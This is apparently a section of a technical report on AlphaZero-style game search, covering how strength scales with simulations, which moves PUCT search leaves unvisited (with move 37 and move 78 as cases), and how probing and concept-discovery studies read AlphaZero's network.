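### How strength grows with the search budget

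In Go, strength rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the search budget, so each doubling adds a similar number of points. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* gives these estimates for the late KataGo network:

| Simulations per move | Gain over no search | Estimated rating among human professionals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,738 |
| 8 | 325 | 3,063 |
| 512 | 1,762 | 4,500 |

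With eight simulations, the network improves from the level of a weak professional to roughly that of the world's top 500 players. According to the paper, play becomes superhuman at about 128 simulations. Over the six doublings from 8 to 512 simulations, the rating rises by about 240 points per doubling. A replica of AlphaZero gained 1,040 points in Go when its budget rose from 800 simulations to 16,000, which is also about 240 points per doubling.

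These gains probably overstate the benefit against other opponents, because the KataGo figures come from games between versions of KataGo. The gain per doubling also seems to shrink at large search budgets. For an older KataGo network, the same paper extrapolates a gain of 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 simulations, or about 150 per doubling.

The gains in chess are smaller. Leela gained its 566 points by going from one evaluation to 400 simulations, which is between eight and nine doublings, at an average of about 65 points each. In Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board, Jones found that strength rose slowly with the first few simulations, then quickly, and finally levelled off.

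### Trading training for search

A better-trained network needs less search to play at the same level, and Jones measured how much less. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The agents searched 64 positions per move during training, and he saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages. Every pair of snapshots played 1,024 games. Jones set perfect play at a rating of zero, using a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

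In the range where more training still helped, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. This can also be written as a power law. Let each player have a strength γ = 10^(R/400), where R is the Elo rating, so that the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. A gain of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute C then means that

γ ∝ C^(500/400) = C^1.25.

An agent with twice its opponent's compute has odds of 2^1.25, or about 2.4 to 1, and wins about 70% of games. Jones rounds this to two-thirds. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar power laws for agents trained on Connect Four and Pentago, whose strength also grew with network size.

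Jones then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 positions per move. For each tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could do with about fifteen times less compute during play and keep the same rating. At a fixed strength, therefore,

compute during play ∝ (training compute)^(−1.18).

An agent that searches 64 positions per move should need to search only about four to play equally well if the same network trains for ten times as long. Another tenfold increase would call for less than one position, but a tree must have at least one node, so the search can't shrink that far. With only one node, the agent plays its raw policy.

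Jones had expected compute to help much less during play than in training, so the nearly even exchange between them surprised him. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that may come up.

Two agents can therefore have the same rating even if one has a weak network and a large tree and the other has a strong network and almost no tree. The more an agent relies on its trained network instead of search, the less its tree shows about how it chose a move. Jones showed this trade-off only for Hex on small boards, where perfect play is within reach. The chess comparison above points the same way, since the new Leela network needs one pass per legal move to match AlphaZero's 400 simulations.

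### How often does the search change the move?

A rating gap measures the average effect of the search on results over many games, not how often the search changes the network's move. A search could add hundreds of points by correcting one losing blunder per game and otherwise playing the raw policy's move, or by making a small improvement on every second move.

In *Derived metrics for the game of Go*, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) analysed every position in four Go games with KataGo networks of two sizes, each at an early and a late stage of training. They measured the "hit rate", the share of positions where a long search chose the move that the raw policy ranked first. The table shows results for the weakest and the strongest of the four networks.

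| Game | Early 20-block network | Final 40-block network |
|---|---|---|
| Famous game of 1846 | 61.0% | 64.1% |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, game 2, 2016 | 55.7% | 58.0% |
| Japanese title match, 2019 | 53.3% | 61.0% |
| Amateur game, 2020 | 58.5% | 61.2% |

The search kept the strongest network's first choice in about 61% of positions. The sample is small, and successive positions in a game resemble each other. The rate also depends on the number of simulations. After only a few, the priors still dominate, so the search nearly always chooses the policy's top move.

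The search can change a move without improving it. Many Go positions have several moves that are about equally good, and choosing one over another has little effect on the result. In the hit rate, such a switch counts the same as correcting a serious mistake. Agreement is also ambiguous, since the search may have run thousands of simulations to refute alternatives before settling on the policy's first choice.

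To take account of the size of each change, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also compared the network's whole list of move probabilities with the search's visit shares. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(a) ln (p(a)/π(a)),

where p(a) is the prior of move a and π(a) is its share of the visits. D is zero if the two lists are identical and grows as they move apart. Moves without visits would make the formula divide by zero, so the researchers left them out and rescaled the remaining priors. In the eight-simulation example, this removes move C and changes the priors of A and B to 0.63 and 0.37. Against visit shares of 0.375 and 0.625, D is about 0.13. Over 915 positions from games between strong amateurs, with 100,000 simulations each, the stronger of two KataGo networks had a lower average divergence, but its largest disagreements were more extreme.

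The figures for chess are less direct. Monroe and colleagues trained small networks of 2.5 to 4 million parameters on Leela's self-play games, and the networks matched the moves played 57–59% of the time. Those moves came from searches by a much larger network. Because self-play involves some randomness and many positions have several good moves, even an ideal network would score well below 100%. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, small searchless transformers picked Stockfish's top move up to 63% of the time. Neither result shows how often search changes the move that a full-size Leela's policy would choose in an ordinary game.

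Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the 8,648 puzzles that its raw policy had failed, and the most visited move was correct in 99.4% of them. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and in about two-thirds the policy had preferred a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check. Because the researchers chose these puzzles for the policy's failures, the results don't measure how common such positions are in real games.

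## Which moves does the search never examine?

The search can replace the network's first choice only with a move it has visited. Whether a move goes unvisited, as move C did in the eight-simulation example, depends on its prior, the search budget and the value the program gives to untried moves. The PUCT rule combines these three, so a reader can use it to predict which moves a search will leave out.

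### The condition for a first visit

Take a position that the search has visited N times, and a legal move with prior p that it has not tried. Let Q₀ be the default value of unvisited moves. The move's visit count is zero, so its bonus has a denominator of 1 and its PUCT score is

Q₀ + c · p · √N.

The search tries the move once this score is higher than that of every other move. Suppose the best of the other moves has an average value Q*, and has so many visits that its own bonus is close to zero. If Δ = Q* − Q₀ is the gap between the two values, the first visit comes roughly when

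c · p · √N > Δ, which means N > (Δ / (c·p))².

The number of simulations a move needs to get its first visit grows as 1/p², where p is its prior, so a move with half the prior needs four times as many. With a gap of 0.2 and c fixed at 1.25, a move with a prior of 1% gets its first visit after 256 simulations. A move with a prior of 0.01% needs (0.2/0.000125)², or 2.56 million. AlphaZero's c grows during the search and reaches about 3.9 by the time this move gets its first visit, which cuts the number to about 260,000.

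The same condition gives the lowest prior a move can have and still be visited within a given budget. After 800 simulations, AlphaZero's training budget, c is 1.29 and √N is 28.3, so p must be at least 0.2/(1.29 × 28.3), or about 0.55%. Because priors add up to 1, at most 181 of the 361 legal moves on an empty Go board can have priors above 0.55%. With this gap, the search therefore leaves at least about half the board unvisited, whatever the priors are.

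These figures ignore the leading move's own bonus. Including it raises the thresholds slightly. If the leading move has a prior of 0.5 and 700 of the 800 visits, its bonus is 0.026, and the threshold rises from 0.55% to 0.62%. The difference is larger in very small searches. For move C in the eight-simulation example, the short formula predicts a first visit after 16 simulations, but under the full rule the visit comes after 32.

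A single visit is also a poor test of a move, because it runs the network once on the position right after it. Each visit makes the next one harder to get. If the gap stays the same, a move that already has n visits gets another when

N > ((n + 1) · Δ / (c·p))².

A second visit therefore takes four times as many simulations as the first, and a tenth visit takes a hundred times as many. If the first evaluation is too low, the gap widens and later visits take even more simulations.

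The tree stores the prior of every legal move in each expanded position, so a reader can list the unvisited moves and check that the PUCT rule excluded them.

### What an untried move is worth

The gap depends on the engine's default value for unvisited moves. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives AlphaZero's default as 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts an untried move as a loss, as in DeepMind's pseudocode. Two of its co-authors, Julian Schrittwieser and David Silver, helped to build AlphaZero.

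In an even position, the best move is worth about 0.5 on this scale. The gap is then about 0.5 instead of 0.2, and an 800-simulation search without noise skips moves with priors below about 1.4%. This threshold rises to about 2.5% if the best move is worth 0.9 and falls to about 0.3% if it is worth only 0.1. An agent with this default therefore examines fewer alternatives when it is winning than when it is losing.

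In *Improving AlphaZero Using Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, Czech, Korus and Kersting (2021) use a scale from −1 to +1 for their chess engine CrazyAra, score unvisited moves as −1, and start c at 2.5. The gap and the constant are both double AlphaZero's, so their ratio is unchanged, and at small budgets CrazyAra's threshold is almost the same as AlphaZero's.

KataGo's default follows the position instead. In Wu (2019), *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced the program, an unvisited move starts at

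V − 0.2 · √(total prior of the visited moves),

where V is the average value of the position it is played from. Once the visited moves hold most of the prior, the default is about 0.2 below that average. If the best move is close to the average, the gap is then about 0.2 whether the player is winning or losing. KataGo uses c = 1.1, so a move with a prior of 0.0001 would need about 3.3 million simulations.

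### Noise and forced visits

In training, a missed move does lasting damage, because its prior falls further and the next search is even less likely to try it. AlphaZero's random noise at the root counters this by replacing each prior with

0.75 · p + 0.25 · η,

where η is the move's share of the noise. In Go, the noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of probabilities, with a parameter of 0.03. A parameter this small puts most of the noise on a few moves. A move with a prior of 0.0001 needs η to be at least 0.022 to pass the 0.55% threshold. On an empty board, this happens in about one search in thirty. Over millions of training games, the search will therefore sometimes try even very unlikely moves.

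The noise affects only the root, so it doesn't help the search find an unlikely reply deeper in the tree. It also weakens play. During training, KataGo plays most of its moves after quick searches, and Wu turns the noise off in those searches so that the program plays as well as it can. Czech and colleagues turned it off for their matches, arguing that noise at the root mostly goes to bad moves because most legal moves are bad.

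Wu noticed that a good move could get a visit through noise and still go undiscovered, because its first evaluation was poor and the search didn't return to it. KataGo therefore sets a minimum number of visits for every root move that has at least one:

minimum = √(2 · P · N),

where P is the prior including noise and N is the number of simulations so far. After 800 simulations, a move with P = 1% must have four visits. With a gap of 0.2, the ordinary rule would give it one. These forced playouts don't supply the first visit, which still depends on the prior and the noise.

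Most forced visits go to bad moves, which the network would otherwise learn to predict. KataGo therefore subtracts the extra visits before it records the training target, unless the search found the move to be good. When Wu removed both forced playouts and the subtraction, KataGo's rating after about two days of training was 1276 instead of 1329, and it needed about 1.25 times as much training to reach the same level. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* also reports faster learning after adding the two techniques to a different training method.

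### Choosing at random which moves to search

When a search has fewer simulations than there are legal moves, it must leave some moves out. Danihelka and colleagues show that searching only the moves with the highest priors can make an agent weaker than its own network. Suppose three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third wins. An agent that picks its move at random in proportion to the priors wins 20% of the time, while one that searches the two most likely moves and plays the better of them never wins.

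Their program, Gumbel AlphaZero, draws the moves to search at random in proportion to their priors, and never draws the same move twice. To do this, it adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each prior and takes the moves with the highest sums. In the example, the winning move is among the two drawn with probability

0.2 + 0.5 · (0.2/0.5) + 0.3 · (0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.49.

After searching the drawn moves, the program adds to each move's sum a term that increases with the move's value, then plays the move with the highest total. Danihelka and colleagues prove that, on average, this move is at least as good as one drawn from the raw policy, provided that the search evaluates the moves correctly.

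Tests of the Gumbel method used MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the rules. On a 9×9 Go board, standard MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the full board with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version was at least as strong as the standard one.

In Danihelka and colleagues' Go experiments, Gumbel search considered at most 16 moves at the root, although a full-size game starts with 362 legal moves. When they measured its playing strength, they set the random numbers to zero, so it searched the moves with the highest priors. Its guarantee of policy improvement applies to the average over random draws, so the search can still miss the best move in a particular game.

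Another approach uses several agents with different priors. Zahavy and colleagues (2023) trained a diverse team of AlphaZero-style chess players, so that one player can search a move that another neglects.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised the commentators, who almost all said that no human would play it. Google wrote after the match that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move. A later summary, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, gives a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used" without mentioning humans, which wrongly sounds like the chance that AlphaGo would play it.

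According to Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, the 1 in 10,000 figure for move 37 is a policy network's estimate of how likely a strong human was to play it. The network had learned to predict human moves from about 30 million examples by strong players on an online Go server. AlphaGo's search used the same network to suggest moves, so the move's prior was probably also close to 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo also had a stronger policy network, which had improved by playing against itself. Dean reports that this network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a conventional Go program, while the network that imitated humans won 11%. The search still took its candidates from the network that imitated humans, so moves that humans avoid were at a disadvantage.

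Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high value to overcome such a low prior. That explains why the search kept returning to the move, but not how the move got its first visit, since the search had no value for it until then. The first visit depended on the search budget. With AlphaZero's constants and a gap of 0.2, it would take about 260,000 simulations, or just over four seconds at the 60,000 positions a second that AlphaZero reached in chess. This is only a rough guide, because AlphaGo used other settings and combined its value network with fast playouts, but it does show that the search budget in a match can be large enough to reach a move this unlikely.

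The search explains much of AlphaGo's decision to play move 37. The policy network rated the move as extremely unlikely, but AlphaGo played it because the positions that followed looked good in the search. Why they looked good depends on AlphaGo's value network and playouts. A move equally surprising to humans might have a high prior in AlphaZero, because AlphaZero's policy learns from its own searches instead of from human games.

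### Move 78

Lee won the fourth game after his move 78, a white stone placed between two black ones. Google also gave this move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), the DeepMind team spent the next day looking for a bug and found none, and team member Ioannis Antonoglou told the outlet that the only problem was Lee's move.

The first-visit condition suggests how AlphaGo could have overlooked Lee's move 78. When AlphaGo chose its own move 37, that move was at the root and could draw on the full search budget. But when it chose move 77, Lee's move 78 was one of many possible replies in a position below the root, so the N in the formula is the number of visits to that position. With 10,000 visits, AlphaZero's constants and a gap of 0.2, the threshold would be 0.12%, more than ten times the estimated probability of Lee's move. AlphaGo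 would then have chosen move 77 without considering move 78.

This explanation is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that AlphaGo's tree lacked the move. It also can't explain any mistakes AlphaGo made afterward, because once Lee had played the move, the next search started from the position after it and the move's low prior no longer mattered. IT Brew writes that the move seemed to put the program "on tilt". If AlphaGo did play badly after the move, it was probably misjudging positions that it did examine. In June 2016, AlphaGo developer Aja Huang said that the team had fixed the weakness and that the program now kept its advantage after move 78.

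### Connect Four and Chomp

Nobody knows the best move in most Go positions, so researchers can rarely tell how often a search misses it. They can in smaller solved games such as Connect Four and Chomp, where an exact solver can list the best moves in a position. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style agents on both games in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with every square below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses.

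The agents played 60 full games against themselves in each setting, and the researchers also tested them on positions reached by random moves:

| Game | Best move found in full games | Best move found in random positions | Games without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 58.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 50.0% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 40.0% | 0 of 60 |

On both non-square Chomp boards, the agents made a mistake on the first move of every game. Only one of the 110 possible first moves wins on the 10×11 board, and the agents ran 800 simulations per move. In the square-board games that Kong and colleagues printed, the agents found a winning move whenever there was one. Square boards have a simple winning plan, which is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner and then mirror the opponent's moves.

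Kong and colleagues do not report visit counts for the moves the agents missed, so the searches may have skipped those moves or examined and undervalued them. A Connect Four position has at most seven legal moves. If the search there also ran 800 simulations, it would normally have visited them all, so the mistakes probably come mostly from wrong values or from neglected replies deeper in the tree. In Chomp, which has about a hundred legal moves at the start, low priors are a more likely cause.

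The researchers then added a term to the training loss that pushed the network's priors towards the solver's best moves, without changing the search. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the new agents played all 60 games perfectly. On the 9×10 board, they played 34 perfectly and found the best move 94.8% of the time. This suggests that the network's training was the main obstacle, and that 800 simulations can be enough if the network directs the search to the right moves. The improvement in Connect Four was smaller, from 78.5% to 84.9%, and the agents still played no perfect games. Even on the 10×11 Chomp board, the improved agents found the best move in only 82.9% of the random positions.

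Self-play can also fail to expose the network's mistakes. In 14.4% of the Connect Four positions that the solver showed were lost for the player to move, that player won because the opponent missed the winning line. The training data then records the lost position as a win. Kong and colleagues suspect that such errors contribute to the weakness, but they didn't vary the search budget to separate the causes. Each of their Chomp agents also learned from only about 7,000 games, while DeepMind's chess agent learned from 44 million, so the failure rates don't apply to programs trained on that scale.

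### Do enough simulations reach every move?

If the search runs long enough, it will visit every move with a prior above zero, because an unvisited move's exploration bonus grows without limit as √N grows. Czech and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of search finds the best move with enough simulations, but they add that, in practice, AlphaZero's search often needs an impractical number of simulations to return to the best move when its first evaluations were misleading.

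How useful the guarantee is depends on the search budget. The table shows the lowest prior at which a move gets a first visit, using AlphaZero's growing c. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to an even position in an engine that counts untried moves as losses.

| Visits to the position | Where this budget occurs | Lowest prior visited, gap 0.2 | Lowest prior visited, gap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | AlphaZero's training searches | 0.55% | 1.4% |
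| 100,000 | CrazyAra in five seconds, low end | 0.021% | 0.052% |
| 800,000 | CrazyAra in five seconds, high end | 0.0045% | 0.011% |
| 3.6 million | AlphaZero in one minute of chess | 0.0016% | 0.0041% |

In a serious game, the search examines most moves at the root. A search of a few seconds reaches moves with priors of around 1 in 10,000, and a search of a minute reaches moves with even lower priors. In training, with 800 simulations, many root moves get no visits unless noise raises their priors.

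The guarantee is much weaker below the root, because every position there gets only a fraction of the visits. Suppose a search runs 300,000 simulations, and each move on the principal variation gets 60% of the visits to the position before it. Ten moves down the line, the position has about 1,800 visits. With a gap of 0.2, moves with priors below about 0.35% get none. A strong reply with a lower prior would be missing from the tree, and a reader would see no sign that the line might fail there.

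Czech and colleagues tried to make the search less dependent on the priors. With a small probability, their program starts a simulation that leaves the best known line at a random depth and tries an unvisited move. It branches off at the root about half the time, and the probability halves with each level further down. It doesn't pass the resulting values up to the positions above the branching point, so a random bad move can't distort their averages. In crazyhouse, a chess variant where players can put captured pieces back on the board, this gained about 100 Elo points at five seconds per move. The gain in chess was much smaller, and all of their search improvements together, including this one, added about 69 points.

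## What do probing studies find inside the network?

The search takes its priors and leaf evaluations from the network, so explaining why it skipped a move or rated a position highly requires looking at the activations in the network's layers. These activations have no labels, and researchers have interpreted them mainly by probing, which tests whether a concept people already use, such as an attack on the queen, can be predicted from a layer's activations.

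### How a linear probe works

A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given position. A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen concept from them. To build one, a researcher labels many positions with the concept, runs the network on each, records one layer's activations and fits the probe to the labels. A linear probe predicts with a weighted sum,

ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b,

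where z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations, and fitting supplies the weights w and the constant b. The researcher then scores the probe on positions that played no part in the fitting.

The probe is kept simple because a more powerful model could compute the concept from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then not show that the network represents the concept. McGrath and colleagues also penalized the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so each of their probes uses only a small part of a layer's 16,384 activations.

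A probe's accuracy means little without controls. The input already contains all the information about a position, and a layer can't add to it but can make it easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe directly on the input to see how much the network's computation had helped. They also trained probes to predict random numbers attached to the positions. A probe that could predict these could fit anything, so its success with real concepts would be poor evidence that the network represents them.

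For concepts with a range of values, the score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the true value, ĉ the probe's prediction and c̄ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers balanced the two answers and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so human concepts inside its network can't be the result of imitating people. McGrath and colleagues took some of their concepts from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine whose hand-written evaluation adds up terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other features. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins, open files and details of pawn structure. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they trained each probe on up to 100,000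 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. They did this for every concept at each of the network's twenty blocks, and at many checkpoints over a million training steps.

Probes could decode many concepts, some of them complex. A probe on the tenth block was poor at predicting Stockfish's total score for a position before training step 16,000, but its r² was above 0.75 by step 64,000 and levelled off around step 128,000. Many other concepts began to appear around step 32,000, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results.

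Different concepts are easiest to read in different parts of the network. Probe accuracy for a threat of checkmate in one move rose from block to block, so the network must represent something about the opponent's next move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines this kind of look-ahead in Leela. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that the bishop pair is clearest in the middle to late layers and only late in training. Accuracy for Stockfish's overall threat score and for material imbalance peaked in an early block and then fell sharply, so probing only the last layer would miss these concepts. The network may use them as intermediate steps and then discard them, or it may store them later in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

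Probes could barely decode some concepts at any depth in the network, especially concepts about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. Other concepts, such as the number of pieces one side has, were easy to predict from the input, so probing for them showed nothing about the network's contribution.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe that predicts Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all twelve where it was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search plays out exchanges before evaluating a position. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its leaf evaluation has to take the capture into account. These errors probably reflect a real difference between the two evaluations.

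Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author, studied games between successive checkpoints before seeing the probing results. He judged that the version at step 32,000 beat the one at step 16,000 mainly because it evaluated material better, and that later versions gained most from evaluating king safety better.

### Predicting the value output from concepts

A concept can be present in a layer without affecting the network's output. McGrath and colleagues therefore asked how well human concepts predict the value output v. They fitted the formula

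v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where the c's are the values of human concepts and the function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to +1. This formula uses no activations. It is a readable substitute for the value output, made from concepts a chess player knows.

When the only inputs were the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled near the piece values that beginners learn. The researchers then replaced these inputs with six of Stockfish's broader terms. Material began to matter at step 16,000, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from about step 32,000. Space, which measures control of territory, began to matter late and had a small weight. Material imbalance contributed almost nothing.

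The weights show which human concepts go with a high evaluation on average. They don't show that the network computes its evaluation this way, and the main results don't report how much of the value output the six terms account for. Explaining a single leaf evaluation would require that figure and the size of the error in that position.

### Limits of the probes

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe measures a correlation, so it may be detecting something that usually accompanies a concept in human games instead of the concept itself. Testing the probe on new positions from the same source wouldn't expose this. They also acknowledge that there is no score above which a concept definitely counts as present.

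A low score is ambiguous too. If the network marks an attack on the queen at the queen's square, a probe limited to a few activations will focus on the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss attacks elsewhere. A low score for "threats" could also mean that the network rates threats differently from Stockfish.

Researchers usually separate cause from correlation by changing one thing and observing the effect. This is hard in chess because changing one concept can change another. For example, moving a queen out of danger when it is pinned to its king exposes the king to check. Researchers can alter the activations directly, but this may put the network in a state that no real position produces.

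Probes also find only what someone thought to look for. To avoid this, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which compresses the activations of each block into 36 patterns without labels. Some patterns were easy to interpret, such as one in the third block that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained, and those layers are closest to the outputs that the search uses.

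### Testing whether a Hex agent uses what it encodes

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, combined probes with tests of play. They studied the strongest of Jones's Hex agents on a 9×9 board at 21 points in its training. The concepts they tested were nine patterns of cells that Hex players learn to recognise. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and the pieces connect.

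The researchers generated 2,500 boards for each concept, with and without the pattern. As a control, they shuffled the cells by a fixed scheme, which keeps the information but destroys its meaning in Hex. They trained one probe on the real boards and another on the shuffled ones. The difference in accuracy shows how far the network represents the pattern itself.

The agent then played 100 test boards per concept, on which it had to use the pattern correctly or lose. By the end of training, it passed these tests for all the patterns that help to connect pieces. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. It still wasted moves on them in about 25% of the tests, and the probes for dead cells were also weaker. A plausible reason is that a wasted move doesn't change the result of a game the agent is winning anyway.

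The agent's play improved on the tests before the probes improved, and the search passed the tests before the raw policy did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovered the concepts and that the network learned them later by imitating the search. Early in training, a reader could therefore have seen in the tree how the agent refuted an attack on a bridge. Later, the network's priors would contain much of that knowledge, and the tree would show only that the correct reply had a high prior.

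Lovering and colleagues did not test whether altering a concept's representation changes the agent's play, so the link between encoding a concept and using it remains a correlation. They also point out that an agent could pass every winning test by following one general rule, blocking the opponent's chain when it is about to win.

Probing also works on engines outside the AlphaZero family. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) applied it to Stockfish, which now evaluates positions with a neural network. Stockfish's network is paired with a different kind of search, so what it encodes may differ from what AlphaZero's network needs.

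### Finding concepts from the search tree

Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, so they could not start from a list of human ones. They used the search tree instead. When the search prefers one line to another, they reasoned, there is usually a concept that distinguishes the positions in the two lines. Their method, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2025, has five steps:

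1. Choose difficult positions. The researchers compared the final AlphaZero with an earlier version rated 75 Elo points lower, and kept the 3,974 positions from AlphaZero's games where the two networks preferred different moves.
2. Run the search on each position. Take the line it prefers and some inferior lines, with clearly lower values or fewer visits, that branch off at various depths.
3. Find a direction in the network's activations that separates the preferred line from the others.
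4. Keep the direction only if another network can learn something useful from it.
5. Keep it only if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games.

In step 3, the direction is a list of numbers v, one for each activation in a layer. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations at depth t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those at the same depth of an inferior line. The program looks for the v with the smallest total size Σ|vᵢ| such that

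v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every depth t.

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the alternative. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece. As printed, the condition also holds if v is all zeros, so the actual calculation presumably requires some minimum difference. Keeping Σ|vᵢ| small makes most of the numbers in v zero.

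The researchers checked the method on concepts with known labels. On held-out positions, the inequality was true 99% of the time for the presence of a piece, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's terms, while a random direction would satisfy it about half the time. When they pushed the network's activations in the direction of a strategic theme, AlphaZero's raw policy solved more puzzles on that theme. This is causal evidence, which McGrath and colleagues' probes did not provide, but it covers only themes that people already knew, not the new concepts.

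### Filtering for teachability and novelty

To test whether a concept was teachable, Schut and colleagues collected positions that illustrated it. Their student was the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that agreed with the final network's first choice in fewer than 20% of these positions. This requirement removed 97.6% of the concepts. They trained the student to copy the final network's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's own positions improved much more on that concept than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

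To test for novelty, the researchers ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. They extracted the main directions along which each set of activations varied, and tried to rebuild every concept from each set of directions. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it more accurately than those from human games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters.

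This measure of novelty is indirect because it compares how AlphaZero's network represents two collections of games and does not account for what chess players know. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could count as new.

### The grandmaster experiment

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked at home on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They spent two hours choosing moves in unfamiliar positions, an hour studying the same positions with lines from AlphaZero's search, and then two hours on new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

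The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. The number solved can be calculated from these percentages and the paper's totals, which work out to 12 puzzles per phase for three of the players and 16 for the fourth.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Rise in points | Puzzles solved before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 | 0 and 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 | 4 and 7 of 12 |
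| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 | 3 and 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 | 6 and 7 of 16 |

All four players improved, but one player's gain of 6 points amounts to a single puzzle. Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. A simple test that treats the puzzles as independent and equally hard would put the probability of such a rise by chance below one in twenty. But the puzzles varied in difficulty, which Schut and colleagues say may have affected the scores.

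The experiment had no control group, so nobody solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, or after studying lines for unrelated concepts instead. Some of the improvement may come from practice, or from learning that the answers in this test tend to be unusual moves. The researchers did include a control in the test with student networks, where they trained some of the networks on random positions. A similar control would have made the human result much stronger.

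"Correct" also meant the move AlphaZero chose. The researchers removed positions where AlphaZero's evaluation seemed unreliable, and they marked a matching move as wrong if the player's written reasoning was mistaken. The score still measures agreement with AlphaZero, which isn't always good chess for a person. In one puzzle, AlphaZero forced a draw that a grandmaster would have avoided to keep winning chances.

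The players' comments show more of what they learned. In one position, AlphaZero attacked a knight with its bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. After studying the line, the player called the idea clever because the provoked pawn move spoils one of Black's plans and gives White's advancing pawns a target. Schut and colleagues add that the pawn move weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Chess players already know the bishop manoeuvre, so the novelty is in how AlphaZero combined it with the sacrifice. For another concept, about playing for space despite having less material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in one afterwards.

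Schut and colleagues did not define the concepts in words. They taught them through examples and tried to describe them by linking them to human concepts that tend to occur in the same positions. The resulting graph contains 29% of all possible links, too many to single out a few that define a concept. In the bishop example, the strongest links are to space and recapturing, but those words would not lead anyone to the move. The method therefore partly explains why the search preferred a line. It shows that a direction inside the neural network separates that line from the alternatives, though a grandmaster is still needed to put that direction into words.

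### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for concepts without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. If h is the list of activations, D the dictionary and f the strengths of the features, training minimises

‖h − Df‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

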